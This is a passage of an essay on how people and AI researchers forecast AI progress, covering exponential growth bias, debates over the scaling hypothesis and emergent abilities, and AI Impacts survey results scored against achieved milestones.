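This disagreement has arisen over METR's time horizons. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a paper in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that the apparent exponential was an S-curve about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same day, which the essay treats as an amusing case of "exponential blindness". But we need measurements of the new models, not just their release date, to tell whether the curve is levelling off. The researchers were asking a fair question,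 even if their answer was wrong.

### Events that change the pace

Trend damping concerns what people expect when nothing unusual happens. Ostinelli and Luna (2024), in *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations*, studied how people revise a forecast after an unexpected event, such as a sudden rise or fall in carbon emissions that changes the course of global warming. They found that people adjust their forecasts too little for events that speed a trend up, compared with events that slow it down. They attribute this to people applying a naive physics of moving objects to trends, because in daily life moving things slow down readily but speed up only when something pushes them.

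When growth is exponential, overlooking an event that would speed it up causes a larger error than overlooking one that would slow it down. Suppose a forecaster expects four doublings, which is 16-fold growth. An event that removes one doubling leaves 8-fold growth, a drop of 8, while an event that adds one leads to 32-fold growth, a gain of 16. If the two events are equally likely, the average outcome is 20-fold growth, so a forecaster who ignores both is too low on average. A forecaster who allows only for the slowdown is lower still.

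People expect some changes to continue rather than fade. In the five studies in *Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015), participants learned about experts who had revised the probability of an event such as a landslide or an earthquake. Participants saw a trend in as few as two forecasts and expected the next revision to go the same way. They had little reason to expect this, because an expert who could foresee the next revision should have made it already.

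### Unwelcome forecasts about AI

People may also doubt a forecast because they don't want it to come true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Meikle and Bonner (2024), in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, tested this for AI in two experiments with several hundred people in the United States. They found that people underestimate AI and reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when these follow from a growth rate they predicted themselves. Meikle also illustrated exponential growth bias with the everyday example of doubling a penny 64 times. The University of Kansas, in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, gives the result as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

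The idea goes back to Meikle's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, which reported six studies with separate samples, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one study, 802 participants first chose a statement about how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or computers than humans, with options from a hundred times to a million times. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%.

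Meikle then calculated what each participant's two answers implied for 50 years later. Someone who had said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 50% a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with the conclusion drawn from their answers from 1 to 7. A comparison group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans, on the assumption that people would not mind computers surpassing chimpanzees.

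Average agreement was 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. Even the human group's average was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so "reject" overstates what the typical participant did.

The gap may have causes other than motivated reasoning. Many people may find it more plausible that computers will outdo chimpanzees. A participant who had picked 50% casually may also have decided it was wrong after seeing the figure of 600,000. It is reasonable to doubt an assumption after learning what it implies, especially an assumption about a yearly percentage increase in "intelligence", which has no agreed unit.

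Meikle's next study kept humans in every version of the predictions and varied the stated consequences. In it, 639 people rated four predictions, for instance that by 2060 machines will be able to do most tasks that people do today. Agreement averaged 4.16 among those who read only the prediction, 4.15 among those who also read that this would free people to pursue their passions, and 3.66 among those who read that it would create mass unemployment, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. Logically, either addition should have lowered agreement, because a claim about machines and their consequences is less likely than the claim about machines alone, but only the unemployment one did. This could reflect motivated reasoning, but participants may also have expected capable machines and doubted that they would cause mass unemployment.

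The last study, with 909 people, tested whether dislike makes people underestimate compounding. Participants read that machines would either help people or replace them in a growing number of jobs. The number grew by a fixed 50,000, by 10% or by 50% a year. Participants then judged whether machines would be involved in essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth rate. Agreement was again lower when machines would replace people, by 0.34 standard deviations. Meikle predicted that this gap would widen at higher growth rates, as it should if dislike makes people underestimate compounding, but didn't find this.

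The dates make this test hard to interpret. Participants' average agreement was 3.99 for claims about the year 4516 and 3.63 for claims about 2055. A difference of about a third of a point for nearly 2,500 extra years suggests that most people were reporting an attitude to machines and hardly considering the date. The date of 2055 was also too late. If the number of jobs starts at 50,000 in 2018 and grows by 50% a year, it passes the study's 125 million in 2038.

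### Overestimates of AI

The dissertation also contains evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would manage various tasks, including four that Meikle says they had already managed. The median answers for those four were between 2020 and 2030. This shows that people hadn't kept up with the news, which is different from misjudging growth. It is also doubtful that computers had managed one of the four, identifying types of cancer, because the evidence Meikle describes is that IBM's Watson system had recommended the same treatments as doctors.

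Meikle then put questions from older expert surveys to 388 members of the public. They gave earlier dates than the experts had, though Meikle had expected later ones. For machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among the public and 2045 among the experts. For a computer that passes an hour-long Turing test, in which a questioner can't tell it from a person, it was 2030 among the public and 2040 among the experts.

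Forecasts about self-driving cars give another reason for caution. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Meikle that such cars would probably not drive 90% of the miles in the United States until 2025 or 2030, and he thought most experts were more optimistic. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. In 2025, people were still driving almost all of the miles in the country.

People can overrate present AI too. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,237 people, found that participants expected AI to make them faster at simple mental tasks, but they took about as long with it as without it. People can evidently overrate a tool and still underestimate its successors, so neither error implies the other.

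### Which explanation fits which evidence

Three explanations for low forecasts remain: people miscalculate compounding, have learned to expect growth to slow, or are unwilling to believe the result. The experiments distinguish between these explanations better than real forecasts do.

| Finding | Miscalculated compounding | Learned expectation of slowing | Unwillingness to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
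| People underestimate savings that grow at a fixed rate | Explains it | Does not | Does not |
| Stating the doubling time improves answers | Explains it | Does not | Does not |
| People flatten steep straight lines | Does not | Explains it | Does not |
| People exaggerate shallow trends | Does not | Explains it | Does not |
| People forecast higher values for profits than for losses | Does not | Might | Explains it |
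| People agree less with unwelcome AI predictions | Does not | Does not | Explains it |

The clearest evidence against unwillingness as the main cause is that people underestimate how savings grow, even though most would be glad to have more money than they expected. Research from the pandemic similarly tests whether people flatten trends because they have learned to expect growth to slow. In the first experiment in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated US case numbers for the five days that had just passed. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their estimates formed a nearly straight line, which an expectation of future slowing can't explain because those days were already over.

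Straight lines involve no compounding, so the damping that Harvey and Reimers found in people's forecasts of them must have another source. But the size of this damping is uncertain, because Ciccione and colleagues found that people extended straight lines with little bias.

In Harvey and Reimers' third experiment, some participants read that the chart showed a company's profits and others that it showed its losses. Forecasts averaged about 2.5 pixels higher for profits than for losses, on a chart whose rising curves reached 350 pixels. Participants may have been hopeful, or they may have expected managers to try to reduce losses. The effect was tiny compared with the Swiss students' errors in compounding. Meikle's effects are harder to compare because a third of a standard deviation on an agreement scale can't be converted into years or doublings.

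Of the three, the learned expectation of slowing is the most likely to affect professional forecasters even when they work carefully, because someone who has calculated the growth correctly can still look at the result and lower it. Researchers could detect this by asking for the expected doubling time in the first year and again in the fifth, since a single doubling time would not show it. The difference would show how much slowing the forecaster has assumed, and researchers could then ask why.

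Harvey and Reimers leave open whether people learn one typical growth path for everything or a different one for each subject. They propose an experiment in which people see steep or shallow trends in one subject and then forecast a trend in the same subject or a different one. If the learning is specific to a subject, people who have followed AI closely for years should flatten AI trends less than newcomers, even if both groups are equally good at mathematics.

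## How the case for scaling was received, from 2018 to 2026

Researchers argued publicly about the future of AI as its trends unfolded, leaving a written record of what they expected and why. Much of the argument was about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that developers can make AI far more capable mainly by training similar models with more compute and data. Critics of the hypothesis were often right that a particular input could not keep growing at the same rate, but they were much less successful at predicting what AI would be able to do.

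### The growth of compute and its first critics

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, compute would have grown only sevenfold. OpenAI cautioned against being confident that this growth would soon stop, but acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it.

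In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long the growth in computing power used for the largest AI experiments could continue before it became unaffordable. The cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. Companies would reach their spending limits sooner. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

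In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel (2018) argued that the same data could be bad news for AI. If it had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute to get from the systems of 2012 to those of 2017, each increase had produced less progress than people thought. Compute also couldn't keep growing that fast, so progress should soon slow. Garfinkel pointed out that in other fields, such as drug development, fast-rising research spending is usually seen as a cause for concern.

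The 3.4-month doubling ended even sooner than Carey's limits required. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model. The 2020 model used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had some two and a half years earlier, when growth at the old rate would have been more than 400-fold. Lohn and Musser expected high costs, scarce chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors to keep growth below its former rate, and researchers to turn partly to other approaches.

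These critics were right about the rate, but developers kept relying on compute. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) put growth in training compute over the previous 13 years at 350 million-fold, which works out to a doubling about every five and a half months. None of the critics had underestimated compounding, and Carey's argument depended on calculating it correctly.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gave a reason why AI researchers kept undervaluing compute. During a single research project, the available compute hardly changes, so building human knowledge into a program seems the best way to improve it. Over a longer period, compute becomes much cheaper, and simple methods that can use more of it perform better. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

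The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity was still necessary but had moved elsewhere. For example, people had designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and had labelled the training images. Brooks also thought AI could not keep advancing on experiments that only very large companies could afford. Training did become too expensive for universities, but the companies kept paying for it.

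### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, and in May OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, translate between languages and unscramble anagrams when given a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen argued that a model trained to predict text first learns spelling and common phrases. After that, it can reduce its remaining errors only by learning what the text depends on, such as facts, cause and effect, and people's motives. A large enough model with enough data should therefore learn these too.

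Branwen had doubted this argument for years and expected the gains to fade before models reached GPT-3's size. The worries were that training might need more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a design nobody had invented. Branwen thought GPT-3 made these worries much less plausible, because its loss had kept falling as the scaling laws predicted.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that many researchers had considered GPT-3 a waste of money for moderate gains on benchmarks. Five months after GPT-3 was announced, no other organisation had published a comparable model even a tenth as large. Branwen thought this was because DeepMind and Google had the money and hardware but not the conviction that scaling would work, and because DeepMind expected to have to invent the components of intelligence one by one. By 2022 both were making scaling a priority. Branwen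 was an advocate of scaling describing rivals' opinions from outside their laboratories, but the lack of comparable models supports this account.

The scaling laws had predicted GPT-3's loss but not its abilities. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear at this size, and he could not say what a larger model would learn.

### Why progress can be invisible and then seem sudden

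When a task has many steps, small gains in accuracy on each step can greatly lengthen time horizons and can also make test scores jump. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right with probability p gets all ten right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
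| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The model's accuracy on each step rises by 15 percentage points each time. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first improvement would raise the expected score from zero to one, and the last would raise it from 11 to 60. A forecaster who saw only the first two scores would have little reason to expect the fourth, but one who measured the accuracy of each step would see steady improvement.

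The loss can also hide progress. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a woman called Janelle, in which a model must choose between "he" and "she". Readers would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but always choosing correctly instead of guessing lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, because the loss is an average and the choice affects only one word.

The public often sees old models. Branwen noted in 2022 that people were still judging AI by free translation and captioning services, which were far behind the best laboratory systems. When a company releases a much better model, users see several years of progress at once.

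### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and called them emergent. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

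One of their examples shows why a model's failure at a task shouldn't be assumed to be permanent. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times the compute, later did much better than chance.

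In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, just as in the ten-step example. They found mostly smooth improvement when they used continuous measures. But they allowed that some real jumps could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

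Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found the loss improved while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they had also seen jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model can't lose credit for a partly correct answer.

Later studies found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), rescored two large multiple-choice exams by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Performance still began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models whose training differed only in its random starting point. On an addition task, the models' results formed separate clusters rather than a continuous spread, even on a continuous measure.

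In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked inside small language models for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They trained ten models at each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating a sequence, some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

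These models had at most 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's, and the tasks were simple. If large models behave the same way, the chance that a training run produces an ability may rise smoothly with scale, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. Developers can afford very few runs at the largest scale, so they would see a jump and could not use the smooth average to predict exactly when it would happen.

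### Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall

The psychologist Gary Marcus has warned of limits to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, since 2012. He wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and made the case again in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus in March 2022.

Marcus argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding them. He added that the laws are observations rather than laws of nature, and could stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a recent competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, a program built on hand-written symbolic rules had beaten the best deep-learning entry by about three to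 one. Marcus wanted systems that combined symbolic rules with deep learning.

Other doubters made more specific predictions. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger GPT models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning. The creators of MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems on which the best model scored about 7% in 2021, thought substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale.

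Google's Minerva raised the best score on MATH to 50% in June 2022, three months after Marcus's essay. Minerva was a very large model with extra training on mathematical text, and it wrote out its working and took a majority vote among many attempts. The benchmark's creators were partly right that scale alone would not be enough, but the other improvements arrived quickly. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Cotra and Piper report in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2023) that its programming and reasoning surprised many academics who had already seen ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, said that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard.

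Marcus's complaints about reliability have held up better than his metaphor of a "wall", since language models still sometimes produce confident but false statements. A predicted "wall" is also hard to score unless the forecast specifies which measure will stop improving and when.

### The reports of slowing in late 2024

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, had levelled off. The next month he pointed out that there is only one internet to learn from. When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM remarked that several people in the field now seemed to see diminishing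 returns, Marcus replied that the phrase came from his 2022 essay.

These warnings had a sound basis, and Branwen had listed a shortage of text among the possible obstacles in 2020. But developers had already found another use for compute. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason at length, and then gave them more compute to answer each question (test-time compute). OpenAI had released its first such model, o1, that September. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult US mathematics exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training.

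Forecasts of smaller gains from pretraining were largely right, but anyone who concluded from them that AI's abilities would stop improving was wrong, because they assumed that no other source of gains would appear.

Advocates of scaling had also changed their position. In 2020, Branwen expected models to grow to trillions of parameters. In 2022, after the Chinchilla results showed that developers had been training models on too little data for their size, Branwen predicted that parameter counts would stop rising. If "scaling" can mean more parameters, more data or more reasoning, depending on what has worked lately, the scaling hypothesis is almost as hard to refute as the claim that scaling will hit a wall.

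### Judging the future by what AI can do now

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters keep imagining future AI as a better version of present AI. In 2013, the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation a computer might face. Deep learning removed that requirement. Other economists then described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, a description that fit the systems of the mid-2010s but not the models that write text and code. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that included neither programming nor mathematics.

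Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise US output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would be worth the cost in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. These tasks would become about 15% cheaper, raising productivity on them by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

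The disagreement is about the first two numbers, which describe AI at the time of the estimate. If language models could affect 60% of tasks and automation were worthwhile in 70% of those, the same method would give about 7.4%. These higher values are only illustrative, but they show how much the estimate depends on assuming that AI's abilities won't change for ten years.

Erdil accepts that past trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. For tasks it can't yet do, Erdil recommends roughly estimating their difficulty from the human brain's computing power and learning data. This avoids assuming that a score near zero will stay there. However, the brain shows only that a task is possible, not when AI will be able to do it.

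### The comparison with early Covid-19

In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared commentary about AI with early reactions to Covid-19. In the first weeks of the pandemic, politicians and journalists had treated it as a remote possibility, even though the growth in cases already showed what was coming. He thought people were making the same mistake when they concluded that AI progress had stalled because AI systems made errors or because they noticed little difference between two successive models.

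Schrittwieser relied mainly on METR's time horizons and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By May 2026, METR was warning about measurements above 16 hours, so the forecast appears to have come true, at least for software tasks at a 50% success rate.

Schrittwieser's analogy with Covid-19 is weaker than his forecast. Epidemiologists know why cases grow exponentially, since each infected person infects others, and they know why growth must end. Nobody has an equally good theory of why AI time horizons double. Covid-19 cases also stopped doubling every few days once people changed their behaviour, so the pandemic is an example of an exponential trend that slowed as well as one that people ignored. Schrittwieser worked for a company that benefits from confidence in AI, although that does not affect whether the measurements were correct.

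### Predictions that came too early

Doubters could also point to decades of failed promises. In 1957, The New Yorker described an early neural network as capable of what amounts to thought. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. After 2011, IBM promoted Watson as a revolution in medicine, but it later sold off its health business. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus noted in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

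Pessimists also made mistakes in the same period. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks had severe limits. They also doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Marcus, a critic of exaggerated claims for neural networks, calls those doubts unduly pessimistic in hindsight.

Self-driving cars are the most expensive recent example of over-optimism. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The company opened a small service in one city in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. This is partly because driving demands extreme reliability. A car that needs human help once every 1,000 miles will complete 99% of ten-mile trips without it, enough for an impressive demonstration, but will need help about ten times over 10,000 miles. For this reason, Branwen predicted in 2022 that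 self-driving cars would make no major progress within two years, though he was optimistic about almost everything else.

Branwen's other forecasts from that year had mixed results. In later notes, Branwen wrote that the most important mistake was predicting that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. ChatGPT came out six months after that prediction, and competing companies rushed to release their own chatbots.

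Anyone who picks cases after learning how they ended can make either side look foolish, by citing the many people who doubted scaling before GPT-3 or the many who were enthusiastic about robotaxis. Sutton's four examples all support the bitter lesson, and Erdil's all show economists who expected too little. Failed attempts to scale up a method are harder to find because few people publish or remember them. People who write well-known essays also tend to hold stronger opinions than the typical researcher. Measuring how often researchers expected too little progress requires asking many of them the same questions before anyone knows the answers.

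## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers nearly the same questions about the future of AI four times since 2016. In each new survey, respondents have expected human-level AI a little or a lot earlier than in the one before, and AI has already done some things they thought were decades away. But slight changes in wording can shift their answers by decades.

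### The four surveys

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it widened the pool to six publication venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

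The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone uses them, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) calculates its headline date for HLMI from several answers per person. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

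| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, despite the release of GPT-3. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the eight years, the expected wait shrank by 27 years. The surveys mostly sampled different people rather than tracking changes in the same people's views. Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. Grace and colleagues found no sign that the wider pool of respondents in 2023 made a notable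 difference.

Respondents revised distant dates far more than near ones. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on the tasks that machines still had to master, the HLMI and task dates should have moved by more similar amounts. Many respondents seem to have had a general impression of how far off human-level AI was, and ChatGPT seems to have changed it.

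Two other polls are hard to compare with the AI Impacts surveys because they used less demanding definitions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a poll from before the first AI Impacts survey, in which the median respondent gave a 50% date between 2040 and 2050. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22% said that artificial general intelligence already existed, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll's definition required a system to match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply.

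### Why two similar questions get such different dates

AI Impacts asks other respondents about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour is fully automated when this is true of every occupation. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date for full automation of labour was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI.

Taken literally, the answers make little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. The gap has appeared in all four surveys. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain it.

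Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that thinking about "every task" does not. Respondents may also overlook the instruction to ignore adoption, because an occupation disappears only when employers stop hiring people for it. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

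Forecasts also depended on whether the question specified the probabilities or the years. In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines these two estimates, which correspond to about 2040 and 2057. The Swiss students who estimated epidemics also expected faster growth when they had to give a date. Their answers could be checked against a correct one, but nobody yet knows which group of researchers was closer.

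Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no settled opinion. Someone who works on computer vision may never have considered when machines will do every job, so they make up an answer on the spot. Small hints in the wording then have a large effect.

### How much the calculation matters

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the results depend on choices the researchers made after collecting the data.

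When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every point exactly, the combined result hardly changed. The gamma curves could be inaccurate for individual respondents, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

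How people's answers are combined matters more. Suppose five researchers give the chance of full automation by some year as 0%, 5%, 20%, 80% and 95%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. Real answers are about this divided, especially on occupations. The mean probability that machines can do all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority who consider it very unlikely even in the distant future lower the mean. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. Respondents in 2023 gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance of full automation, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years.

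Adamczewski's most consequential choice was to treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and weight them equally. Combining the answers this way, and using medians instead of means, gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the published HLMI date, although the survey answers are the same. Most of the shift comes from including the question about occupations, since Adamczewski's other changes barely affect the 50% date for HLMI alone.

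Reporting the 2023 survey's two dates separately has let readers choose between them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and one gave both that and the later date. This is a reason to average the two, although one can object that they contradict each other.

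A single date also hides how much the respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of them gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048. They seem to have been unaware of this. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Scoring the milestones

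Nobody can score the predicted dates for HLMI yet, but respondents have also predicted when AI would reach many narrower achievements. In 2023, Alexander graded 32 of these predictions for the magazine Asterisk. The table shows twelve of them, with the last one updated for the mathematical results of 2026.

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2022 survey | When AI did it |
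|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
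| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Outrun the best people over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

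Alexander judged the 2016 respondents "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than their median forecast dates, another five had come within about a year of them, and six were overdue.

The count partly supports this verdict. The median forecasts had 11 of the 32 milestones happening by 2023, and Alexander judged that 11 had happened, but only five of these were among the 11 predicted. The 2016 respondents had predicted the overall pace well but the order poorly. For example, they expected AI to master StarCraft and Angry Birds six years before it could explain its moves in a game or write simple code.

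The grading is also rough. Alexander counts two of the six early milestones, including speech transcription, as achieved in the table for 2016 but not in the one for 2022. Without those two, the 2016 respondents would look slightly too optimistic.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. By 2023, AI had reached nine milestones, all before the median forecast date, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Three of the nine had happened before the survey. AI had reached the poker milestone in 2019, for example, but respondents expected it in 2027. Like the members of the public whom Meikle questioned, they had not kept up with the news, so these three misses weren't forecasting errors. That doesn't explain another five, which ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed and which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

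Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If researchers habitually say "ten years", they will look accurate about anything that happens to take ten years. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if everyone had repeated the same wait. Alexander's tables also support the suspicion, since 15 of the 32 median dates in 2016 were exactly ten years away, and 22 of the 32 in 2022 were exactly five or ten years away.

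An assessment made in 2023 could not fully account for milestones forecast for the distant future, and the largest error has since appeared among them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The 2016 respondents' date for publishable theorems was therefore about forty years too late. The 2022 respondents gave an earlier date, 2037, which was still too late, and the 2023 respondents gave a later one, about 2045.

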